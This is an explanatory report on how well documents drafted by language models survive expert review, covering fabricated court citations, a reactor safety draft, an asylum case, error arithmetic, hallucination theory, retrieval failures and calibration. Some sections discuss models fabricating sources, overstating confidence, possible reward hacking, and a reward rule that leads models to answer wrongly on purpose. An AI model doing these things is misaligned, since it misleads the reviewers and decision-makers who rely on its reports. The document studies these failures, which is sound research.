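# How well documents written by language models stand up to expert review in high-stakes decisions

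## What reviewers rely on when they read a document

In expert review, a qualified person examines a document before anyone relies on it to make a decision. A judge reads the parties' briefs before ruling, and safety analysts review the case for a reactor before anyone may run it. Reviewers have always taken much on trust, because checking everything would mean redoing the work. Lawyers, engineers and officials now use language models to draft all or part of these documents, and the drafts read well even when their contents are wrong. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, which excludes any filings where nobody noticed the fabrication.

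### How a model writes, and what can go wrong

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To write, it computes how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is given the text so far, picks one, adds it, and repeats. None of these steps involves looking anything up. Legal citations follow a regular format, with party names, a volume, an abbreviated series title, a page and a year, so a program that predicts text well can produce a citation in that format whether or not the case exists.

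A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) notes that the term now means different things in different contexts, while *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it only for plausible falsehoods. Jennifer Walker Elrod, chief judge of a US federal appeals court, borrows a plainer definition from another judge in a sanctions order, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026): the program "generates facts that, well, just aren't true". Plausibility matters to a reviewer because implausible falsehoods tend to be easier to notice. Support matters too, because a model can cite a source for a correct statement that the source does not contain, and a reader who relies on that source is then right only by chance.

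In documents that argue from sources, two kinds of hallucination need different checks. A *fabricated reference* is a citation to a case, study or document that does not exist. An *unsupported claim* cites a real source that does not say what the document attributes to it. Liu and colleagues divide legal errors into five types: a citation to nothing, a case name joined to another case's reference, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a ruling that the cited case does not contain. A search in a legal database will usually expose an invented case or a mismatched name, but someone has to read the source to catch a false quotation or a misreported ruling.

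Courts seem to be getting more errors that reviewers can catch only by reading the cited case. Elrod observes that the problem is now often false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases, and lists 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other misstatements from a single reply brief. One of the five claimed that an earlier decision had reversed a sanctions award, when it had affirmed the award.

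### From drafter to decision-maker

Producing and using a document involves four roles. A drafter writes the text, with or without a model. A signatory submits it and takes responsibility for its contents, an expert reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on it. One person may fill two of these roles. For example, a judge both reviews a brief and rules on it, though the opposing lawyers do much of the reviewing first.

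Each of these people assumes that someone else has already done part of the work. The signatory assumes that the drafter opened the sources. The reviewer sees a signature, assumes that the sources exist and that the text reports them roughly correctly, and spends the available time checking whether the argument follows. The decision-maker assumes that someone would already have objected to a serious fault.

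The law gives some grounds for this trust. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal contentions have a basis. A January 2026 guideline from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma adds that the signatory is fully responsible for the text however it was produced, and that a reasonable inquiry requires a human to verify the cited authority.

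*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent suit in the US District Court for the District of Kansas, produced an unusually full record of how lawyers review a brief in practice, because the judge made Lexos's lawyers explain themselves under penalty of perjury. The brief argued for keeping Lexos's technical expert in the case after the expert had worked from an incomplete definition of a key term. The lawyer who wrote it asked ChatGPT twice for supporting case law, the second time telling it to act as a judge and write an order in Lexos's favour, and did not check the results. Five lawyers signed the brief, including two who never looked at it. A junior associate added exhibit numbers and suggested small typographical changes, but had not been told to second-guess a colleague with thirty years' experience. The local lawyer who filed the brief received the draft on the day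 of the deadline, read it through, and checked no citations because none looked suspicious.

That local lawyer had shown some care in an earlier filing in the same suit, noticing an incomplete citation, looking up the case and correcting the reference. Such checks catch errors that are visible on the page, but ChatGPT's citations were complete. *Hockett v. City of Topeka* came with a docket number, a database number, a date and a quotation. Neither the case nor the quotation existed, and the docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that the judge reading the brief had presided over. Overstock's lawyers found the errors and listed them in a table attached to their reply, but the judge learned of them only months later.

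Reactor safety documents go to specialists rather than opponents. A documented safety analysis describes a nuclear facility, its hazards and possible accidents, and the measures that control them. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Idaho National Laboratory in which a model drafted one chapter of a preliminary analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The tool used *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a model writes from passages that software first retrieves from chosen sources. The software split the engineering documents into chunks, converted each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gave GPT-4o (2024) the chunks that best matched the request.

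The right documents were available, but the draft still gave the containment building's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres a second instead of the 5,500 in the design document. (Two newer models gave the correct figure from the same prompt.) A reader couldn't spot the error from the sentence alone. The laboratory's safety analysts had enough general knowledge to object to passages about boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other kinds of reactor. But general knowledge doesn't reliably expose a wrong number of a believable size. The dependable way to find one is *source tracing*, which means checking that the passage cited for each claim supports it.

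In administrative decisions, the authority that writes the reasons has often also made the decision, so the first outside reader may be an appeal judge. The British Home Office refused a Moroccan woman's asylum claim, citing an official country policy note dated July 2021 as saying that she could return safely. The first judge to hear her appeal relied on the same note. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026) reports that nobody could find the note when the case reached a higher court, the Upper Tribunal. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* quotes the judge's conclusion that "it appears that no such CPIN [country policy note] has ever existed". The judge thought the refusal letter had features consistent with machine-written text, though this remains unproved. The Home Office later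 produced a different internal note, which does not conclude that Morocco is safe for a woman in her situation.

### Measuring whether a document withstands review

How well a document withstands review depends on three quantities: the error rate in the draft, the share of errors that review catches, and the effect of the surviving errors on the decision. The error rate and the catch rate combine into a simple estimate. Let *n* be the number of checkable claims in the document, *e* the share of them that are wrong, and *d* the detection rate, meaning the share of wrong claims that review finds (also called the *recall* of the check). Then

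expected surviving errors = *n* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose a document has 100 checkable claims, each with a 3% chance of being false, and a review catches 80% of the false ones. The draft contains 3 errors on average, and 0.6 of an error survives review (100 × 0.03 × 0.2). Although that average is below one, the chance that at least one error survives is about 45% if errors occur independently. Each claim has a 0.006 chance of being both false and missed, so the chance that all 100 claims come through clean is 0.994^100, or about 55%.

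An error rate of 3% is plausible. When Liu and colleagues gave ChatGPT models 92 legal drafting prompts, the share of invented or mismatched citations was 1.23% for early GPT-4o models and 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. These figures exclude misquoted and misreported cases. They also found that newer models put more citations into each document. This raises *n*, which affects the result as much as any other term in the formula. With 300 claims instead of 100, and the same error and detection rates, the chance of at least one surviving error rises to about 84%.

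A second reviewer helps a great deal if that person checks the document without relying on the first review. Two independent reviews that each catch 80% of errors would leave 0.12 errors on average, compared with 0.6 after one. The Lexos brief had five signatures, but everyone relied on someone else to check it, so the extra signatures did not raise the detection rate.

Institutions often know one of these numbers without the other. The Home Office uses a GPT-4o tool to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the tool suspended, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the ministry removed 9% of the summaries in the pilot because they were too inaccurate or incomplete to keep. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that specialists checked 203 summaries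 after the wider launch in April 2026 and failed 45 of them (22%). These rates are per summary, so they are of little use for estimating *e* for single claims, but they give some idea of the quality of the drafts.

It is much less clear how many bad summaries are caught. The specialists checked about 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Even if they missed nothing, a random check of that size would catch only about three of every thousand bad summaries. Ministers answer that caseworkers still read every document, and caseworkers may well catch many errors by doing so. The inbox where caseworkers can report bad summaries received seven reports in four months, which Illingworth sensibly treats as evidence about the inbox rather than the summaries.

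An error's effect on the decision is even harder to quantify, because it depends on what the decision-maker would have done without the error. Appeal judges sometimes have to answer that question in a single case. A Canadian tribunal stripped a man of refugee status partly because of a quotation, attributed to the Federal Court, that criminal harassment is a serious crime. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that the reviewing judge could find no such statement in the court's rulings. The judge would have treated a forgotten citation, or an accurate paraphrase without one, as harmless. But this quotation appeared to settle the pivotal question in the case, so the judge sent the matter back to be decided again. The man's lawyer does not believe that AI was involved and suspects carelessness. People invented legal authorities before language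 models existed, and the effect of those errors has to be assessed in the same way.

### What the formula leaves out

Counting errors gives every error the same weight. The Lexos brief attributed a sentence to one decision when it came from another, but the statement of law was correct, and a new citation would have fixed the error. The same brief cited *Liquid Dynamics*, a real case, for the proposition that courts may admit an expert who used a partly incorrect definition. In that case, the appeals court had upheld the exclusion of expert evidence because it rested on an impermissible definition. Each of these counts as one error in *n* × *e* × (1 − *d*). A better measure would weight each claim by the harm it could do if false, then add up the weights of the false claims that reviewers miss. The weights would depend on the decision, because the leak limit matters enormously to a containment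 analysis but hardly at all to a site description.

Errors also cluster in particular documents. In the Lexos brief, ChatGPT supplied every citation except generic references to the standard for expert evidence, and the US District Court for the District of Kansas found a problem with every citation it supplied. Suppose that out of 100 documents, each with 100 claims, 90 contain no errors and 10 contain 30 errors each. The error rate is still 3%, and an average of 0.6 errors per document still survive review, but only about one document in ten leaves review with any errors, and each of those has six on average. Clustering partly helps attentive reviewers, because one bad citation is a strong reason to check all the others, but it misleads anyone who samples a few documents and happens to draw clean ones.

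Finally, *n* includes only claims, so it misses omissions. The analysts who read the Idaho chapter complained that it lacked critical facility-specific information and contained few numerical parameters. Engineers had not yet settled some of those values, and others were in tables that the retrieval software could not read. A reviewer could confirm every sentence of such a chapter against its source and still not learn what was missing. The Home Office's marking form for interview summaries does include a question about whether a summary left out the most important facts. According to Illingworth, a low score on that question cannot fail the summary by itself; a summary fails only if the marker finds it factually inconsistent or of no use for getting oriented in the case. The asylum seeker, who is best placed to spot a missing fact, never sees the summary.

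## Why models write false statements and false references

A language model trained only on true statements would still write some false ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove a version of this claim in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which revises the argument of their earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Developers first train a model to predict text (*pretraining*), then use examples, human ratings and automatic scores to make it a useful assistant (*post-training*). Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces false statements for statistical reasons, and that post-training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing.

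### Writing is at least as hard as classifying

To write only valid statements, a model needs a way to tell them from invalid ones. If telling them apart is hard, writing only valid ones should be hard too, and the theorem makes this relationship precise.

Take a finite set of plausible texts, of which *V* are valid and *W* are wrong. A classification test draws half its items from the same source as the training text, which contains no errors by assumption, and half at random from the wrong texts. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. The rule is to call a text valid if its probability is above 1/*W*, and wrong otherwise. Let *m* be the share of test items that the rule misclassifies. Then the share of wrong texts among those the model writes satisfies

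error rate ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*W* − *δ*

Here *δ* is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real text that those texts make up.

The proof is short. A wrong text above the threshold adds 1/(2*W*) to *m* and more than 1/*W*, which is more than twice as much, to the model's error rate. A valid text below the threshold also adds to *m*. If *δ* is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as real text does. Only a little of that probability can fall on valid texts, at most 1/*W* each and *V*/*W* in total, so the rest must fall on wrong texts.

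Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data. A model that has to give a date can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 365 days. Each date's probability, 1/365, is then just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and *m* is one half. There are two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), so *V*/*W* is 2/364, and *δ* is zero because nothing lies above the threshold. The inequality therefore gives an error rate of at least 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

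If the model always answers "I don't know" instead, it makes no errors. The inequality allows this because *δ* rises to 1 when the model gives all its probability to a response that never appears in the example's real text about birthdays. So the theorem shows that a model must hallucinate if its probabilities match those of real text in this limited sense and there are many more ways to be wrong than right, but not that every model must. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its training score just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

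### Rare facts and references

A model can learn to avoid misspellings it has never seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has to have seen each one. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it hasn't seen with a method from Alan Turing, in which the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts correction terms, which lower the figure to about 18% for a well-calibrated model and 100 million training examples. Country capitals appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

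References don't fit this explanation well, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People publicise their publications on web pages, CVs and reading lists, so relatively few should appear only once in the training data, yet false references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the problem, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but they don't predict an error rate for it, so the most quotable part of the theory is least informative about the errors that reviewers of legal and scientific documents most often look for. Obscure court rulings may be more like birthdays, because many are seldom mentioned in later judgments.

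### Why grading rewards guesses

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gives partial credit at best. Developers use these scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release.

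A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from guessing is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right then gains by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2), and one that is 70% likely to be right loses (0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2). At exactly 75% the two choices are equal. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would make guessing pay from 67%.)

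Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four models from late 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% and right answers from 71% to 61%. Anyone who ranked models by accuracy alone would reject the safeguard in both cases, though a lawyer would presumably want it.

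When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. Without the safeguard, stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Objections to the argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a model has no alternative to guessing, because it must produce a next word whatever it has learned, and that rewards can change only the style of its output. This seems too strong, since "I don't know" is also a string of words, and the models in the SimpleQA experiment produced it more often as the stated penalty rose. A more defensible objection is that models may not abstain on the questions they would get wrong, and the scores below zero give this some support.

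Others think hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the counterexample of a program that has a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Both can be right, since that program fails to match the truth on most questions but never asserts anything false. However, it couldn't draft a brief, so the practical dispute is about how much useful text a model can write at a tolerable error rate.

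It is also hard to define what counts as false. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, from 2024, treats any statement that the source of the training text could contain as a fact. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The newer theorem lets the analyst decide which texts count as wrong, but it treats a text with one falsehood and a text with ten as equally wrong, which is crude for long documents.

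The claim that rewards in training cause models to fabricate is hard to test from outside the companies that train them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to test it with 900 questions on law, science and medicine, using open models much smaller than the leading ones. A third of the questions called for well-known sources, a third called for obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct source. Post-training raised the rate of fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in models that had only been pretrained, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. A prompt that only asked for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

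Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that post-training would raise fabrication most where it was most tempting. That didn't happen, and Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven". A model that has learned to follow instructions may instead supply citations because the user asked for them. The checking software also failed to confirm some real works, so some of the fabrication rates are probably too high. To settle whether the reward is the cause, someone would have to change it during training and see whether fabrication changes. The effect of the prompt still matters to anyone drafting documents, whatever causes it, because asking for a legal brief always means asking for citations.

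### How retrieval works and where it fails

Retrieval-augmented generation, which the Idaho laboratory used for its reactor draft, has four steps: splitting the sources into passages, searching them, selecting the best matches and writing. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that work this way. Their examples show errors entering at several points in the process.

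Splitting makes the passages short enough to search and to fit into a prompt. A cut in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception, or an argument from the name of the party who made it. Dantart (2026), in *Reliability by Design*, a study of legal drafting in Spanish, describes software that cuts where the subject changes instead of at a fixed length. In one of the American examples, Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule by citing a case about deadlines in tax court. Magesh and colleagues think the excerpt may have lacked the key information, though the model may also have had it and ignored it. (Outsiders can see which documents these tools retrieve but not which passages reach the model.)

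The search usually looks for passages whose meaning resembles that of the question, but legal terms can sound alike without being related. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude". When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence. The software apparently searched without first identifying what the question was about, as a lawyer would have done.

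The system then selects which of the matches to pass to the model. More elaborate systems add a second, slower model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the list. But a passage can closely match a question and still have no legal force, because it comes from the wrong state or a later court has overruled it. Westlaw's tool repeated a rule from a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point, and gave no citation for it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes its answer first, then adds citations, leaving out any case that Westlaw's database flags as bad law. If so, the overruled rule stays in the answer, but the reader doesn't see the flagged case it came from.

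A model can misreport passages even when the search finds the right ones. Ask Practical Law AI stated that the "undue burden" test still governs abortion regulations and cited three articles, all of which discuss the end of that test. Westlaw's tool said a court had recognised players' property rights in a video game, but the passage described an announcement by the defendant. If the search finds nothing suitable, the model may answer anyway. When asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case by a different judge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search fails.

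### How often earlier legal tools went wrong

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so they couldn't pick questions to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. They put the questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4 between March and May 2024, and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. A further grader, working only from the written instructions, agreed with the original grades on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

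The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers both correct and properly supported, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had the highest hallucination rate. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in just over one answer in six, about the same rate as Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its answers were refusals or lacked citations. More than four in ten of its remaining answers were hallucinations.

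The causes also differed by product. This table gives the share of each tool's hallucinated answers in which Magesh and colleagues found each cause. Some answers had several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
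| Faulty reading or reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool often found relevant material but misread it. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to be wrong. An answer with ten claims will contain at least one error about 18% of the time if each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, and about 34% of the time if each has a 4% chance. So the gap between the best and worst tools could reflect small differences in the error rate per claim.

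All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 working without sources. The comparison may overstate their advantage somewhat, because the researchers told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. They also deliberately chose difficult questions, and the vendors were changing the products during the test. The results are good evidence against the marketing claims of the time, including promises of "hallucination-free" citations, but they are a poor guide to the companies' current products.

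Dantart reports far lower error rates with more elaborate retrieval. Twelve models each completed 75 Spanish legal tasks under three conditions, and lawyers graded the resulting 2,700 documents. More than 30% of citations were false without retrieval. Error rates fell below 0.2% with a system that reordered search results and then checked each claim in the draft against its sources. Dantart deliberately measured errors that could be checked clearly, such as citations that don't exist or stated facts that the case file doesn't support, while Magesh and colleagues also judged whether an answer got the law right. Retrieval may nearly eliminate invented citations but leave misreadings of real ones, which would explain both sets of results. Dantart found that basic retrieval did little to reduce such misreadings.

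### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues distinguish five types of error. The examples below of four types come from court filings. The researchers made up the fifth example, a wrong page number, for their tests.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | A litigant without a lawyer cited *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974). There is no such case. |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. |
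| Wrong page | A citation points to page 511 of a ruling, but the supporting passage is on page 514. |
| False quotation | A plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' "inherent power to police themselves". The quoted sentence is not in the ruling. |
| Misreported ruling | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on how precisely a plaintiff must identify defamatory words. The ruling does not discuss this. |

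A citation can contain several of these errors at once. A tool that links every citation to a real document should prevent nonexistent citations and probably mismatched names, but it does much less to prevent false quotations and misreported rulings. Even a wrong page number makes the other errors harder to find, because a reader who can't find a quotation on the cited page has to search the whole ruling before concluding that it isn't there.

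### Error rates across eight ChatGPT models

Liu and colleagues ran their 92 drafting prompts on eight versions of ChatGPT, released between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found false citations. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked all of them in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, and Westlaw, a subscription database.

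About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a rise unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). The eight models averaged about 11 citations per document. With that many citations, and if errors were independent, about 13% of documents would contain at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and about 53% at the GPT-5.1 rate. The real gap is probably wider because newer models cite more cases per document.

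Later models also cited less familiar cases. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations in other documents, and most were landmarks that a judge might recognise. For GPT-4o the median was as low as 105. This doesn't fit a simple version of the rare-facts explanation, because GPT-4o cited the least familiar cases and still had the lowest error rate. Rarity may well make a citation harder to get right, but differences between models evidently mattered more here. The change also makes review harder, because reviewers are less likely to notice something odd about a case they have never heard of.

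Liu and colleagues tested the models that ChatGPT offered by default to people who didn't pay, and lawyers with specialised tools may get better results. But the rates leave out false quotations and misreported rulings. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, and the rates moved both up and down across eight versions, so we can't safely extend the trend to the models of 2026.

### Errors in documents that people write

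People also make citation mistakes, so the error rates above would be easier to interpret alongside a human baseline. Liu and colleagues provide only limited evidence for one. To test citation-checking software, they collected federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. The software found more than ten citation errors in the original briefs, all apparently typing mistakes. Invented citations were rare in those years, though a federal court in Puerto Rico had dealt with one in 2009.

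Dantart argues that lawyers have always stretched authorities to fit their arguments, and that language models turn an occasional lapse into a routine by-product. The evidence so far fits that view for invented cases. It is much less clear for misreported rulings, because a lawyer who has read a case can still describe it too favourably, and a typing mistake is a poor comparison for that. The appeal briefs don't give a reliable rate for either kind of error. The researchers looked up every citation that the eight ChatGPT models produced, but for the human briefs they reported only the errors that the software flagged, and it missed many wrong page numbers in the same test. A fair comparison would require looking up every citation in both.

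## When stated confidence does not match accuracy

A reviewer with limited time wants to know which claims in a draft are most likely to be wrong. A model can help by stating its confidence in each claim, if that confidence matches how often the claims are right. This match is called *calibration*. When a well-calibrated model makes many claims at 90% confidence, about 90% of them are true.

### Measuring the mismatch

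To measure calibration, researchers group claims by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its claims that are right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (*g*/*N*) × |*a* − *c*|

The sum runs over the groups. *N* is the total number of claims. For each group, *g* is the number of claims, *a* is the share that are right, and *c* is the average confidence.

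Suppose a draft contains 60 claims stated at 95% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 stated at 70%, of which 65% are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The stated confidence is too high in both groups, but the formula would give the same result if it were too low by the same amounts.

A low error doesn't guarantee that the confidences are useful. In this draft 74 of the 100 claims are right, so a model that put 74% on every claim would have an error of zero, but its confidences wouldn't help the reviewer decide which claims to check first. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, usually as the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. For this draft it is 0.59, counting ties as half, so the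 confidences separate right claims from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

### Internal, stated and perceived confidence

A model's *internal confidence* on a multiple-choice question is the probability it computes for the option it chooses. *Stated confidence* is what the model writes about how likely its answer is to be right, as a number or in words like "probably". *Perceived confidence* is how likely a reader thinks the answer is to be right. The reviewer of a brief usually sees only the prose. Internal confidence is also harder to define for prose than for multiple-choice answers, because many different sentences can express the same claim (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, 2026).

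In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models on eight classification tasks. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's internal confidence, measured as the probability it gave its chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. When they first averaged the scores for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48. Averages can therefore make stated confidence look much more informative than it is about any single claim.

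One reason for the mismatch is that many models gave nearly everything an 8 or a 10, which leaves little room to distinguish a doubtful answer from a solid one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also finds that models use only a handful of values when they write their confidence as a number. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its link to internal confidence. Telling the model to report its internal probabilities made no significant difference.

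Because a model's stated confidence correlates only weakly with its internal probabilities, a reviewer can't treat "95% sure" as a reading of those probabilities. The weak correlation doesn't show which kind of confidence is wrong, since internal probabilities can be badly calibrated too.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 or 0.60, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly erred by trusting the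 model too much.

In a second experiment, the model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants' trust fell as the expressed doubt rose. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). This is a problem for anyone reviewing long documents. In the test of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, the tool with the longest answers had the highest hallucination rate.

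The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, probably because they lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An expert reviewer should do better once warned, but the experiment can't show by how much because its participants weren't experts.

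### How training changes calibration

Models that have only been pretrained are often quite well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training tends to undo this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on exam questions before and after post-training. On average, calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22, while accuracy improved by about five percentage points. Most of the increase in calibration error came from the training itself, and a little from the chat format in which people normally use the models.

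In the same experiments, the researchers showed a model an answer, either as its own reply or as something the user had written, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in identical answers when the answers appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to get a less inflated estimate.

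Training on human preferences could cause overconfidence in at least two ways. Human raters compare answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices and use its scores as rewards. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reward models give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a different mechanism, "preference collapse", in which a model learns to put nearly all its probability on one favoured response and does the same on questions where several options should get some probability. Further fine-tuning can restore much of the calibration.

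Rewards for right answers can have a similar effect. If a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is the total probability it gives to right answers. It can always gain by moving probability towards responses that earned the reward, and a confident wrong answer scores no lower than an unsure one. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics this way. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew even though its accuracy improved.

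One remedy is to reward honest confidence as well as correct answers. But rewarding honest confidence alone can teach a model to answer wrongly, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Suppose a model has a chance *p* of being right and states confidence *c*. One standard rule, the Brier score, gives −(1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. For any given answer, the model does best by stating *c* = *p*. But a model that tries its best and has a 60% chance of being right can average at most −0.24, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and states zero confidence scores 0, the highest possible score. Small models trained on this rule alone ended up getting almost every question wrong.

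Adding one point for a right answer fixes the problem. The expected reward becomes

2*pc* − *c*²

which is highest at *c* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model then gains both from stating its true chance and from raising that chance. In the experiments, accuracy stayed close to that of models trained only on right-or-wrong rewards, with much less overconfidence. The balance is delicate, though. Doubling the weight of the confidence terms makes it profitable to give up on any question with less than a 50% chance of success, and on the hardest questions in one reading test accuracy fell from 21% to 10%. Good calibration figures therefore mean little without accuracy figures beside them.

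Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by rewarding the model's reasoning and its stated confidence separately. Across five mathematics tests, this cut calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 while keeping accuracy about as high as under ordinary training.

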